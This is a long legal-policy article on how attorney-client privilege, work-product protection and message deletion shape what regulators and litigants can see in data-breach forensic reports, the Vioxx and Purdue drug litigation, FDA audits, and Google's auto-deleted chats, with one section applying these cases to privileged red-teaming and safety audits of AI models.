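Nobody disputed the first condition, since a bank that loses data on 100 million people can expect lawsuits. Capital One argued that meeting this condition was enough, although it had earlier accepted that both applied. Trenga rejected the argument, which would have let a company protect almost anything it wrote about a large breach.

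Capital One failed the second condition mainly because of its contracts. Mandiant agreed to do virtually the same work for Debevoise that it was already contracted to do for the bank. Capital One argued that a report for business purposes would have focused on repairs, but Trenga found this "hollow". The bank had the burden of proof, and its only significant evidence was that Debevoise had directed the work and received the report first. It also produced a short internal report by its own security team, but there was no evidence that Mandiant would have written something similar without the lawyers.

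Trenga treated the report's wide distribution as evidence that Capital One had needed it for business and regulatory reasons all along. He did not need to decide whether the bank had waived protection by sharing it, or whether the customers had a substantial need for it. The customers received the report under a protective order, which limits who may read it, so the ruling did not make it public.

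Capital One lost mainly because it had kept a forensic firm on retainer, which is good security practice. It called the magistrate's order "unworkable" and said companies would now either stop doing this or hire an unfamiliar firm in the middle of a crisis. Trenga replied that they could use different vendors, contracts or teams for the legal work. They can, but each option costs money, and a new vendor has to learn the company's network while the hackers may still be inside.

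### Clark Hill and Rutter's

Hackers attacked the law firm Clark Hill in September 2017 and published confidential information about a client, Guo Wengui, who sued the firm. Clark Hill claimed to have run a two-track investigation. It said that its usual security vendor, eSentire, had handled the ordinary investigation, and that its outside lawyers had hired another firm, Duff & Phelps, only to help them give legal advice.

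In *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC et al* (2021), Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia read the Duff & Phelps report in private and ordered Clark Hill to hand it over. He found little evidence of a separate ordinary investigation. He saw no sign that eSentire had produced any findings about the cause of the breach, and its work seemed to stop just as Duff & Phelps arrived. Clark Hill had shared the report with its IT staff and the FBI, and the report contained pages of advice on improving the firm's security.

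Clark Hill's own answers hurt its case most. Guo had asked in writing why the attack happened. Clark Hill refused to say, claiming that its understanding was "based solely on the advice of outside counsel" and their consultants. If that was true, there had been no ordinary investigation. The refusal also shows how far a company can take this strategy, because Clark Hill tried to withhold not only legal advice but also the facts it had learned only through its lawyers. Boasberg ordered it to answer Guo's question.

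Boasberg rejected attorney-client privilege too, because Clark Hill had really wanted Duff & Phelps's expertise in cybersecurity. The KBR decision binds him because he sits in Washington. He quoted its definition of privilege but did not discuss its generous test for communications with mixed purposes, and a company could argue on appeal that he should have.

Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, lost for a different reason. It received two security alerts on 29 May 2019 and hired the law firm BakerHostetler the same day. BakerHostetler hired the forensic firm Kroll the next day. The contract's stated purpose was to find out whether anyone had compromised sensitive data, and how much. Magistrate Judge Karoline Mehalchick of the US District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania reasoned in *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021) that the company could not have believed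 litigation would follow when it did not yet know whether it had suffered a breach.

That seems too strict, since people often hire lawyers because they fear a lawsuit over something they have not yet confirmed. The Rutter's vice president who signed the contract gave her better grounds when he testified that he had not been contemplating lawsuits and that Kroll would have done the same work without them. Kroll also appears to have sent its report directly to Rutter's. The company also lost on attorney-client privilege, according to Hunton's *Another Court Deems Forensic Investigation Report Neither Privileged Nor Work Product Protected* (2021).

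Morrison Foerster (2021) points out that other courts have protected such reports, but McGuireWoods' *Another Company Loses a Data Breach Investigation Work Product Claim* describes the winners as "only a handful". One was the credit bureau Experian, which in 2017 didn't have to give its opponents a Mandiant report. Experian had withheld the full report from its own incident response team, which the court took as a sign that the report was for the lawyers. A company therefore has a better claim to protection if the people repairing its systems don't see the whole report.

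### What lawyers changed after Capital One

To learn how such rulings affect practice, Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They approached law firms that insurers recommend to their customers, large firms with cybersecurity practices, and people other interviewees suggested.

None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged forensic firms to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer commissioned written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most 25% afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Another lawyer said that opponents fight hard to get a report, so it is easier to tell them, "I'm sorry, we don't have one."

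The worst incidents were often the least likely to produce a written report. Several lawyers avoided commissioning one if the company's security had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely. One said that "there are times when the findings are just so bad" that nobody should write them down. Others were happy to commission a full report when the breach had harmed nobody. Anyone who studied only the written reports would therefore get too favourable a picture of data breaches.

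Lawyers also edited the reports that did exist. One lawyer told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator remembered arguing with lawyers for two or three days about whether a report could call a particular server vulnerable.

Written recommendations worried the lawyers even more. If investigators suggest nine improvements in writing and the company makes three, a plaintiff in the next lawsuit will ask about the other six. Many lawyers thought it was enough to pass on the advice orally. Investigators disagreed, because lawyers garbled the advice, employees who had heard it later left the company, and a list of 7,000 network addresses is not useful when read aloud. Technical staff also found it harder to get money for repairs without a document to show their managers.

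Regulators had mixed success. One could usually arrange a call with the law firm, and often insisted that the company's technical staff join. It had nearly stopped asking for reports because there usually were none, which it called "a shame", but it could often establish a violation without one. A state insurance regulator did better because it could threaten to revoke a company's licence. Insurers almost never saw anything in writing, even when they were paying for the investigation.

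Trenga and Boasberg seemed to invite companies to use two tracks, with an open report for the business and a private one for the lawyers. Law firms published advice on the method, including Proskauer's *Lessons from Wengui v. Clark Hill* (2021), but almost nobody used it. None of the lawyers ran a second investigation mainly to protect privilege, because they thought it too expensive and unnecessary. Companies often chose to have no report instead.

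### How strong the evidence is

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They found some participants through other participants, and they did not interview companies' in-house lawyers. They took notes because recording made people uncomfortable, and later sent participants a summary to check. The percentages come from individual participants' recollections, not counts of cases. They did not measure whether companies without written reports suffered more breaches later.

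Lawyers in other kinds of internal investigation already preferred oral reports before the Capital One ruling, as the Volkswagen and General Cable cases suggest. The interviewees also had their own interests, since forensic firms would like to sell more reports and follow-up work, and lawyers benefit from a system that puts them in charge. But the central finding is fairly convincing because the two groups largely agreed about what the lawyers were doing, and the lawyers were describing their own conduct. Exactly how often they did it is unknown.

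### Would companies investigate less without protection?

Breach lawyers draw the opposite lesson from the same events. Stark (2020) called the Capital One ruling part of a "disturbing trend" of judges scrutinising the confidentiality of sensitive reports, which class-action lawyers now routinely demand. Brown, Toledano and Sainati (2024) argue that pressure on privilege exposes victims of cyberattacks to more risk, citing the SEC's attempt to get information from Covington & Burling, a law firm that hackers had attacked. Several lawyers in the interview study also thought the courts were wrong. They share the concern about candour that persuaded the Supreme Court in *Upjohn*.

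The interviews partly support them. Lawyers became less willing to commission reports when they became less confident that privilege would cover them. The title of Schwarcz and colleagues' paper blames privilege, but much of their evidence concerns uncertainty about privilege. Lawyers might well commission more forensic reports if courts reliably protected every one. The company's engineers could read those reports, but outsiders still could not.

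The stronger claim, that companies would stop investigating, has less support. A company has to investigate to get hackers out of its systems. Companies also already do a lot of security work without protection, because privilege rarely covers the tests and audits they run before a breach. Most interviewees thought the benefits of that work far outweighed the legal risk, though a few lawyers worried that some clients held back. The Sedona Conference, a legal research group, weighed the arguments for and against disclosure in its *Commentary on Application of Attorney-Client Privilege and Work-Product Protection* (2019). In a later version, the group proposed a new privilege for cybersecurity work, but conceded that the case for covering work done before a breach rested on a "contestable assumption" about what discourages companies.

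### A privilege without lawyers

As a compromise, Schwarcz and colleagues propose that legislators create a Cyber-Incident Response Privilege, which a breach would trigger whether or not a lawyer was involved. It would cover a company's internal technical discussions as well as its consultants' reports. Because the company could not waive the privilege, it could give a full report to a regulator or insurer without losing protection against people suing it. The privilege would not cover security work done before a breach, because Schwarcz and colleagues found little evidence that fear of disclosure was distorting that work.

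They might also add a rule of evidence modelled on one for physical accidents, which stops plaintiffs from using a company's repairs after an accident to prove that the company had been negligent.

In return, companies would have to disclose more. The modest version would take the federal reporting duty that already covers critical infrastructure, such as energy and banking, and apply it to all severe incidents. But Schwarcz and colleagues pointed out that the company would still choose what to collect, and any data it failed to collect would be lost. Their more ambitious version would therefore require server logs, disk images and similar evidence to be preserved automatically, separately from the company's own response. Plaintiffs could obtain this evidence, and software might turn some of it into readable reports.

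Regulators would gain most, because they could ask for a candid analysis that now often doesn't exist. Plaintiffs would get better raw evidence but lose reports like Mandiant's, which they can sometimes obtain today. Neither would necessarily learn much about human decisions. A server log can show when an intruder created an account, but not why a manager ignored a warning about it. The reports on the Hugging Face breach had the same gap.

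### Privileged testing of AI models

An AI developer could use the same arrangement for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model fail) or for an audit of its safety process. A law firm would hire the testers, direct their work and receive the results. The cases here all concern computer security, so applying them to AI is a guess, but a reasonable one because the work is similar.

| AI work done through lawyers | Closest security case | Likely result |
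|---|---|---|
| Routine red-teaming before a release | Premera | Not protected |
| A test done only so that a lawyer can judge whether the company is complying with a particular rule | Arby's | Privileged |
| An investigation after an incident, by a firm already under contract to do the same work | Capital One | Not protected |
| A separate investigation for lawyers, alongside a full ordinary one | Target | Probably protected |

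After a data breach in 2015, the health insurer Premera tried to withhold technology audits done in the two previous years. A federal court in Oregon called them "normal business functions performed on a regular basis" and held that putting a lawyer in charge did not change that. The restaurant chain Arby's had more success in 2019 because it had hired its consultant solely to help a lawyer assess its compliance with a payment card standard.

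Like Premera's audits, Larkfield's pre-release tests were a routine part of its business. Work-product protection would also be hard to claim, because a company cannot normally anticipate litigation over a failure that hasn't happened. A developer already being sued over an earlier model could argue that it expected more lawsuits. Few companies in the security cases could have argued that before a breach.

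Whether privilege covers tests that a statute requires is harder to predict. Schwarcz and colleagues think that technical work does not become privileged merely because the law demands it. But the Sedona Conference suggested that legally required security assessments might be privileged, and the KBR court protected an investigation that regulations had required. KBR was investigating possible fraud, though, which takes legal judgement, unlike counting a model's harmful answers. A developer trying to withhold required test results from a regulator would probably cite KBR, and the regulator would cite Premera.

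Even if privilege rarely covers AI tests, lawyers can still influence the written results. Some of the lawyers in the interview study toned down security assessments before clients saw them, removing dramatic language and unrealistic deadlines. One reason was that testing firms sometimes exaggerate problems to sell more work. One lawyer, given an assessment full of red warnings, told the testers to leave it as a draft. The Premera court said a draft sent to a lawyer for legal advice would be privileged, although the finished audit was not. If Larkfield's red team sent its lawyers a draft and never finished the report, a regulator might get only the test logs and have to work out how serious the failures were.

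## Drug-company documents in the Vioxx and Purdue cases

In-house lawyers at the drug company Merck reviewed almost everything that left the company, including scientific papers before publication, whereas lawyers who run data-breach investigations usually arrive after something has gone wrong. When patients sued over Merck's painkiller Vioxx, the company claimed privilege over about 30,000 documents, and the courts took two years to decide how much of that material was legal advice. By contrast, Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid OxyContin, has agreed to publish privileged documents as part of its bankruptcy. Whatever their lawyers advise, drug companies must also keep some safety records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, can inspect.

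### Merck's 81 boxes

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999, and about 20 million Americans took it. Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004, after a clinical trial indicated that the drug increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Thousands of people sued, and a judicial panel sent the federal cases to Judge Eldon Fallon in New Orleans.

Merck gave the plaintiffs more than two million documents and, in August 2005, a log of those it was withholding as privileged, mostly internal emails and their attachments. *In re Vioxx Products Liability Litigation* (2007), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, describes what followed at unusual length because Judge Fallon expected email to cause the same trouble in other cases. He ordered Merck to send him the withheld documents. Merck sent 81 boxes, nearly 500,000 pages in no logical order, and in April 2006 he reviewed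 the documents one by one. He upheld Merck's claim for only about 491 of them, according to eDiscoveryLaw's *Court’s In Camera Privilege Review Found Only 491 Documents Privileged, of 30,000* (2006).

Merck challenged Judge Fallon's rulings in the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court above him, which praised his effort but found the process inadequate. For more than 200 documents, Fallon had ruled that one copy was privileged and an exact duplicate was not. The appeals court rejected the plaintiffs' argument that Merck had lost the privilege altogether because its log was poor. It suggested that Fallon re-examine 2,000 representative documents, with Merck available to explain them.

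In April 2007 Fallon appointed Paul Rice, a law professor and the author of a leading treatise on privilege, as special master. The new review had four stages:

1. Merck chose about 2,000 documents as a sample. The plaintiffs were suspicious of its selection, and picked about 600 more.
2. Rice read each document and made a tentative ruling. Brent Barriere, a lawyer assisting him, checked the rulings, and paralegals entered them in a spreadsheet to catch inconsistencies.
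3. Merck could object and supply evidence, and Rice then looked at the disputed documents again.
4. Fallon ruled on the remaining objections and ordered Merck to apply the results to all the similar documents it was still withholding.

The figure of 491, which implies that fewer than 2% of Merck's claims were valid, comes from the review that the Fifth Circuit found inadequate. Fallon's final order gives no total for the sample. Rice reversed many of his own refusals once Merck had explained the documents, so the true share was probably a good deal higher.

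### Emails to lawyers and scientists together

Rice asked whether the lawyer had taken part in a message "primarily for the purpose of rendering legal advice or assistance". Merck's staff often sent a draft to lawyers, scientists and marketers in one email and asked them all to review it. Rice reasoned that because the sender had asked everyone for the same thing, legal advice was unlikely to be the main purpose. Unless Merck could prove otherwise, it had to hand over the email and the draft, though it could black out any lawyer's comments that gave legal advice. A draft that went only to a lawyer was normally privileged.

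Similar documents could receive different rulings. In the *Special Master Recommended Ruling* (2007), Rice recommended that Merck produce a 44-page draft presentation on heart-safety results that a Merck employee had sent to a lawyer and two other colleagues on 6 December 2001. Two days later, the same lawyer emailed another 44-page draft presentation on the same subject to two other lawyers and two non-lawyers, and Rice upheld the privilege claim for that one. The two drafts may have been versions of the same slides.

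This looks arbitrary, although a lawyer had sent the second one. Rice also admitted that Merck could have protected its messages to lawyers by sending them separately or as blind copies. But that would have protected only the lawyer's copy. The plaintiffs could still have obtained the scientists' copy, which was the better evidence of what Merck's staff knew.

Merck's main defence was that the FDA regulates drug companies so heavily that almost anything they write can cause legal trouble. Rice partly agreed. He came to see that editing a television advertisement could be legal advice in the drug industry, and he treated replies to FDA warning letters much like court papers. But he wouldn't assume that everything Merck sent to its legal department was privileged, because plaintiffs would then lose access to most of the industry's internal messages.

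Rice was also struck by the lawyers' edits to scientific articles. They had added paragraphs and references to other drugs, and cut whole sections. Joanne Lahner, the main regulatory lawyer for Vioxx, could stop a publication until its authors had dealt with her "mandatory comments". Rice thought this made her more like an executive than an adviser. An executive's decision isn't privileged, even if it follows legal advice exactly, and he saw no reason a company should be able to hide the decision by letting a lawyer make it.

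Merck's lawyers had also checked drafts against a company manual. Rice replied that legal advice concerns society's laws, not a company's own rules. On this reasoning, if Larkfield's general counsel had decided whether the new model broke the company's limit of 5 harmful answers in 100, the decision would not have been legal advice. The same applies to a lawyer's decision about whether OpenAI's procedures required a model to go through its deployment safety board. Such decisions could count as legal advice where a statute requires a developer to follow its own safety policy, because the lawyer would then also be interpreting the law.

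In *Court's Rulings on Merck's Objections to the Special Master's Recommendations* (2007), Fallon adopted most of Rice's recommendations but changed some. He agreed that a lawyer's edits to Merck's prepared answers for a television interview with Jim Lehrer were editorial, and he took the same view of a lawyer's edits to meeting minutes. But he upheld the privilege claim over prepared answers for Merck's representatives, calling it "a close call" because the lawyer had mixed suggestions about style with legal points. In another case, someone had outlined a new design and asked a lawyer for his thoughts. Fallon protected the email but not the attached proposal.

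Merck might be able to withhold more of its emails today in some courts. Under the test that Kavanaugh adopted in the KBR case seven years later, it would only have to show that legal advice was one of the significant purposes of an email. A company could claim that about many drafts it sends to a regulatory lawyer. Judges have since faced similar arguments over Meta's research on child safety.

### What the review cost

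Rice and Barriere charged more than $400,000 to review about 2,500 documents over three months, and the two sides split the cost. Fallon gave Merck until 15 September 2007, just over two years after its first privilege log, to produce the documents that were not privileged. He had held six trials by then, presumably without most of the disputed documents.

Rice blamed Merck for much of the delay because it had filed no evidence for its individual privilege claims, such as a sworn statement from someone who had written or received the email. Some of the explanations its lawyers later gave were good. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2007) upheld one claim that Rice had rejected, because Merck had by then explained that a lawyer supervising an investigation had asked for the report. Rice thought the sampling would have been unnecessary if Merck had explained its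 documents in 2006.

David Alden, a partner at Jones Day, defended Merck in a guest post on the Drug and Device Law blog, though he had not seen the documents. He pointed out that Merck had withheld only about 1.5% of what it had collected, and that in-house lawyers' emails rarely state why someone wanted advice. Proving each privilege claim therefore means finding people who remember the reason, which is very expensive, while challenging a claim costs the other side almost nothing. He also thought Fallon had put Merck's lawyers in a difficult position by telling them to extrapolate. If they handed over a document they still considered privileged, an opponent might argue that they had waived the privilege voluntarily.

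Alden's point about cost is fair, and it applies even more to a company that keeps millions of chat messages. He proposed instead letting plaintiffs challenge a fixed number of documents each month, as a court had done in a case against the tobacco companies. But that court allowed each side only 500 challenges a month, and at that rate challenging all 30,000 of Merck's documents would have taken five years. The 1.5% also contained the messages in which lawyers had reviewed what Merck told the public, so it was not a random sample.

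Nobody found out whether the method worked for the whole collection. Rice (2009) recalled in *Managing the Unmanageable* that the parties settled shortly after Fallon accepted his recommendations. Fallon had planned to have Rice check a random sample of the documents Merck still withheld, and had warned that Merck might have to pay for a full review if it had cheated. The number of documents at stake is also uncertain. Rice put it at 60,000 in his 2007 report and at potentially more than 100,000 in 2009.

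### The report that Merck's board published

In November 2004, Merck's board set up a committee to conduct its own inquiry. The committee hired John Martin, a former federal judge then at Debevoise & Plimpton, to examine how senior managers had developed and marketed Vioxx. Martin and 14 other lawyers worked for 20 months, at a cost of about $22 million. He concluded that the managers had acted appropriately, and Merck published his report in September 2006, less than a week before one of the trials.

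The plaintiffs asked for Martin's drafts and interview notes, arguing that the report was a publicity exercise. Fallon refused in an earlier ruling, also called *In re Vioxx Products Liability Litigation* (2007). He found that Martin's main purpose was to help the board with lawsuits and government investigations, and that publishing the final report did not waive work-product protection for the material behind it. He extended the protection to public relations firms that Debevoise had brought in, but warned that he would reconsider if Merck relied on the report in court.

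Judge Furman reached much the same result for General Motors eight years later, so a company can often publish its lawyers' findings without having to release their notes. Fallon was less convincing when he wrote that the plaintiffs didn't need Martin's notes because they had access to the same employees and documents. Merck was still withholding 30,000 documents from them, and its board's lawyers could presumably have read those.

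In October 2012, a federal judge in New Jersey ordered Merck to give some investors supposedly privileged Vioxx documents that it had produced for government investigations, according to FDAnews' *Merck Ordered to Turn Over Docs in Vioxx MDL* (2012). The order fits the general rule against selective waiver, which the Third Circuit had applied to Westinghouse.

### Purdue's archive

Merck was a financially healthy company with years of litigation ahead of it. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing thousands of lawsuits over its marketing of OxyContin, and pleaded guilty to federal crimes the following year. A judge sentenced it more than five years later, on 28 April 2026, to a $3.5 billion fine and the forfeiture of another $2 billion, as Baranauckas reports in *Purdue Pharma's $5.5B Plea Deal Clinched As Survivors Protest* (2026).

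The public archive comes from the bankruptcy, and Purdue had promised it before the plea. In a press release about an earlier version of its bankruptcy plan, Purdue Pharma (2021) stated that the archive would start with about 13.7 million documents, mostly already produced in legal proceedings, and would eventually hold tens of millions. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected that plan because it would have shielded the Sackler family, who owned Purdue, from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to give up their claims. The ruling also delayed the archive, although the documents were not at issue.

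The replacement plan kept the archive. In June 2025, Purdue Pharma (2025) described it as containing millions of documents about its past sales and marketing, "including privileged documents". That November, Purdue Pharma (2025) said the archive would be larger than the tobacco industry document archive created by earlier settlements. The Sacklers' settlement agreement, which the National Opioid Settlement (2026) site reproduces, also has a section on the archive.

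Purdue's wording is limited to sales and marketing, so a lawyer's advice about how to promote OxyContin to doctors should become public, but advice about defending lawsuits or negotiating the bankruptcy need not. Many documents will fall between these categories, such as a lawyer's comments on how to answer a journalist's questions about addiction, and somebody will have to sort them much as Rice did.

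That job will fall to an oversight board rather than Purdue's old management. Sullivan (2026), in *Members Of Purdue Public Record Disclosure Board Named*, reported on 5 May that groups with claims against Purdue had chosen their representatives on the board. Cole Schotz's piece of the same title gives the board 14 members and puts the archive at about 100 million pages. Purdue's earlier figures counted documents rather than pages, so comparing them doesn't show whether the archive has grown. In May the board still had to create the archive. A few days before Sullivan's report, a court approved the last settlement Purdue needed before its bankruptcy plan could take effect, according to Wittenberg (2026), in *Purdue's $125M McKinsey Deal Gets OK Ahead Of Ch. 11 Exit*.

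Purdue could agree to this because it held the privilege and could waive it. Its creditors had the power to bargain for the documents, and Purdue has little left to protect because it will be liquidated. A solvent AI company would give up much more by agreeing to the same terms, which makes it harder to create similar archives for AI companies.

### What FDA inspectors can see

The FDA could see a drug company's safety data without waiting for a lawsuit or a bankruptcy. Federal regulations require a company to report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning about them, and to keep its records of side effects for ten years. The FDA's guidance on research inspections describes the agency's authority to inspect and copy clinical trial records and to check how companies report problems after a drug goes on sale. Like Larkfield's test logs, these records do not become privileged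 when someone sends a copy to a lawyer.

The delays for other kinds of evidence were much longer:

| What became checkable | Through whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Trial results and reported side effects of Vioxx | FDA inspectors | While the drug was on sale |
| Martin's conclusions about Merck's managers, without his notes | Anyone | Two years after the withdrawal |
| How Merck's staff drafted statements about heart risk | The plaintiffs' lawyers | Three years after the withdrawal |
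| Disputed documents Merck had given the government | Investors suing Merck | Eight years after the withdrawal |
| How Purdue marketed OxyContin, including some legal advice | The public, once the oversight board has created the archive | 2026 at the earliest, 30 years after the drug's launch |

During routine inspections, however, FDA staff do not read or copy the reports of audits that a company's quality assurance unit carries out on the company's procedures. The agency first announced this policy in 1978. In its current guide to the policy, the FDA (2007) explained that it wanted companies to carry out audits that are "candid and meaningful". The argument for privilege in *Upjohn* is the same, but the FDA's protection does not depend on a lawyer taking part.

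The policy is also narrower than privilege. Inspectors may ask the company to certify in writing that it carried out the audit and fixed what needed fixing. They can still read records that regulations require about product failures and manufacturing errors. And they can demand the audit reports themselves in four situations:

- when they inspect the sponsor or monitor of a clinical trial for a specific reason, rather than as a matter of routine;
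- in litigation, which includes grand jury subpoenas and other law enforcement;
- when they have an inspection warrant and a statute gives them access to the records;
- when they carry out a search warrant.

So an auditor can write frankly about sloppy record-keeping without expecting the next inspector to read the report, but the company can't count on keeping it secret after a disaster. An AI regulator with the same policy could always see Larkfield's test logs, and could ask for an internal audit of the release process once the hospital had been attacked.

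The FDA has since abandoned this approach for medical devices. A rule that took effect in February 2026 aligned its requirements with an international standard and dropped an exception that had kept inspectors from seeing internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews. Many commenters on the draft rule wanted the exception back, according to the FDA's response, quoted in *FDA inspections* (LeBlanc, 2024), a post on a forum for regulatory specialists. If device makers' audits now become vaguer than drug companies' audits, that would be some of the first real evidence that candour in audits depends on regulators not seeing the results.

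## Deleted messages and data at Google, Wall Street banks and OpenAI

Merck withheld its emails for years but still had them, so a judge could eventually decide which ones the plaintiffs should get. A judge can't do that with records that no longer exist. Google used a chat setting that deleted messages, which was lawful at first but became improper once the company had reason to expect a lawsuit and so had a duty to preserve them. Google kept deleting messages after that point, and some of its staff avoided writing things down.

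### Google's 24-hour chats

In September 2008 Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, sent employees a memo that mentioned "several significant legal and regulatory matters". He asked them to think twice before writing about "hot topics". He also announced that chats would be "off the record" by default, to avoid "inadvertent retention of instant messages". From then on, Google deleted most chats after 24 hours unless someone turned history on. With history on, it generally kept them for 30 days to 18 months, according to a court filing by the U.S. Department of Justice.

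A company can reasonably keep chats for only a short time, since people joke and speculate in them. But Google left automatic deletion running after it had told employees to preserve documents for a DOJ investigation, which led to an October 2020 lawsuit against Google for monopolising internet search. Google relied on employees under a legal hold to notice when a chat touched on the case and turn on the chat history themselves.

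Ben Edelman, a critic of Google, has collected the filings in *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Search)*. According to the DOJ, Google told investigators that a legal hold suspended deletion, but did not mention the chats. Google could have overridden the chat deletion setting for everyone under a hold, but did so only in February 2023, a week after the DOJ warned that it would seek sanctions.

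Letting employees choose whether to save their chats worked badly. An expert hired by Texas, which is suing Google over its advertising business, studied a log of chats that Google had produced. He or she estimated that Google had lost 87% of the messages, or at least 18,566 out of 21,269, according to Edelman's page *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*. For Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, the share was more than 96%. Nobody in the log had turned on chat history for any conversation. The log covers a limited period, and Texas commissioned the analysis to support its request for sanctions. But the DOJ found similar evidence when it compared chats from two trial witnesses, whose substantive chats rose eightfold after Google stopped the deletion.

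Some employees clearly understood the purpose of the chat history setting. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)* quotes one who told colleagues, "when history is on, it's discoverable", meaning that an opponent could demand the messages. In January 2020 another employee, who was under a legal hold, proposed a chat "with history off and without Nitish". According to the DOJ, she wanted to leave out Nitish Korula because he was also under a legal hold.

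Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps, that its opponents had objected too late and that they could not show any harm. A spokesperson quoted by Legal Dive said Google had produced more than 4 million documents in the search case alone. That is a weak answer because Google had taught its staff to keep sensitive conversations out of the documents it preserved.

### Copying in the lawyers

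A Google training course called "Communicate with Care" gave the example of an employee about to send an email on a sensitive subject. It advised, "Don't send the email," and recommended chatting off the record instead, because Google did not retain chats as it did emails.

Google also trained employees to copy an in-house lawyer on any written message about contracts that shared advertising revenue with partners or required phone makers to install its apps. These contracts were central to the search case. Google first withheld tens of thousands of such records as privileged and later conceded that they were not. When the court asked to see a random sample of 210 emails in which the copied lawyer had said nothing, Google dropped its privilege claim over 26, even though it had already reviewed them several times. In the advertising case, it withdrew or narrowed its privilege claims over more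 than 40,000 documents.

Pichai testified that he had sometimes copied Walker and asked for legal advice when he was really "seeking confidentiality for the document". Merck's lawyers read and edited the drafts they received, but at Google the lawyer was sometimes copied only for appearance. This practice delayed Google's opponents, who could eventually read the emails but not the chats.

Other conversations left no record to delete or withhold. One employee advised colleagues to discuss matters with legal ramifications, such as privacy, "in person, and not in email". Rule 37(e), the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, provides no remedy for records that were never created.

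### Why three judges responded differently

Three federal judges considered Google's deleted chats in cases about different parts of its business. All three criticised the company severely, but only James Donato imposed a sanction. He presided in San Francisco over a suit about Google's app store brought by Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. He called Google's conduct "a frontal assault on the fair administration of justice". In December 2023 he instructed the jury that it had seen evidence of chats "deleted with the intent to prevent their use in litigation", and that it could infer they would have been unfavourable to Google. The wording of the instruction appears in The Verge's *We now know what the Epic v. Google judge will tell* (2023).

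This was a fairly mild form of the severe sanctions that Rule 37(e) allows, because jurors could ignore the suggestion. The *Amicus Brief* from the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group that sided with Epic, quotes Donato's view that the record "amply warranted" something stronger. The jury found against Google. A federal appeals court unanimously upheld the verdict in July 2025, according to JURIST's *US Ninth Circuit affirms antitrust verdict against Google as Epic Games prevails* (2025). But Google had told that court that the chats were not relevant to its legal arguments, so the appeal did little to test Donato's instruction.

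Judge Amit Mehta heard the DOJ's search case in Washington without a jury. He first said he could not tell from the record whether Google had acted with intent, and ordered it to hand over its legal hold notices and statements from 20 employees whom the government chose. In August 2024 he ruled that Google had broken antitrust law. He was surprised at how far Google had gone to avoid leaving written evidence, and warned that a company that leaves preservation to its employees does so "at its own peril". But he imposed no sanction, because the ones the plaintiffs wanted would not affect whether Google was liable. He never decided whether Google had deleted the chats on purpose.

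Leonie Brinkema heard the DOJ's advertising case in Virginia, also without a jury. At a hearing in August 2024 she called Walker's memo an "incredible smoking gun". She explained that if Google had saved chats by default, an employee would have had to delete one deliberately, and the government could have asked why. Because Google deleted them by default, she said, the government could infer nothing from a missing chat. She ruled largely against Google in April 2025 and wrote that its conduct "may well be sanctionable", but she did not sanction it either.

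The judges largely agreed about what Google had done. The main difference was that Donato had a jury. Jurors who don't know that messages are missing may take the surviving documents for the whole story, so somebody has to tell them. A judge who hears a case alone can trust the company's witnesses less, and Brinkema warned Google that she might. Mehta and Brinkema also had enough other evidence to rule against Google, including its contracts, so a formal presumption about the chats would not have changed their rulings.

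That reasoning would be harder to apply in a case about AI safety. Mehta could do without the chats because the antitrust claims did not require him to determine what Google's managers had intended. Someone investigating an unsafe release usually wants to know things like who saw the failed test and what they said about it. If Larkfield had gone on deleting its engineers' chat thread after the attack on the hospital, a jury might presume that the messages were damaging, which could win the hospital its case, but a regulator would still not know who had overruled the engineers.

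Texas has asked the judge to instruct jurors in its case against Google that they must presume the lost chats were unfavourable to the company. It complains that Google put 61 of 202 relevant employees under a legal hold only in 2022, although Texas had first demanded documents in September 2019. *Google Gets AGs' Ad Tech Trial Delayed In Texas* (Berg, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the judge postponed the trial until the Virginia case reaches a final judgment. Advertisers and publishers suing Google in New York want a similar sanction. Google replied that they had not shown it hid anything in the "mountains" of material it had provided, according to *Google Fights MDL Plaintiffs' Sanctions Bid Over Lost Chats* (Sawicki, 2025).

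### The rule that makes brokers keep their messages

A broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers, could not legally have adopted Google's chat policy. The SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers to keep messages they send and receive about their "business as such" for at least three years. The duty begins when somebody writes the message, whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit.

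Bankers nevertheless discussed business by text and WhatsApp on their own phones, where their employers could not save the messages. The SEC calls this "off-channel" communication. In December 2021 it fined JPMorgan's brokerage arm $125 million for the practice. It went on to charge more than 100 firms in all and impose $2.2 billion in fines, according to a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn.

Failing to keep the texts was an offence in itself, so the SEC did not have to prove that the missing texts concealed fraud or that the firms had meant to hide them.

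| What happened to the record | Most companies | A broker-dealer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff deleted a business message before anyone expected a lawsuit | Usually lawful | Breaks Rule 17a-4 if the firm kept no copy for the required period |
| Staff deleted it after a lawsuit was likely | A court may impose severe sanctions, but only if it finds intent | Breaks Rule 17a-4 whatever the intent, and court sanctions are possible too |
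| Staff talked and wrote nothing down | Usually lawful | Usually lawful, but a separate SEC rule requires firms to create certain records, such as the details of each order |

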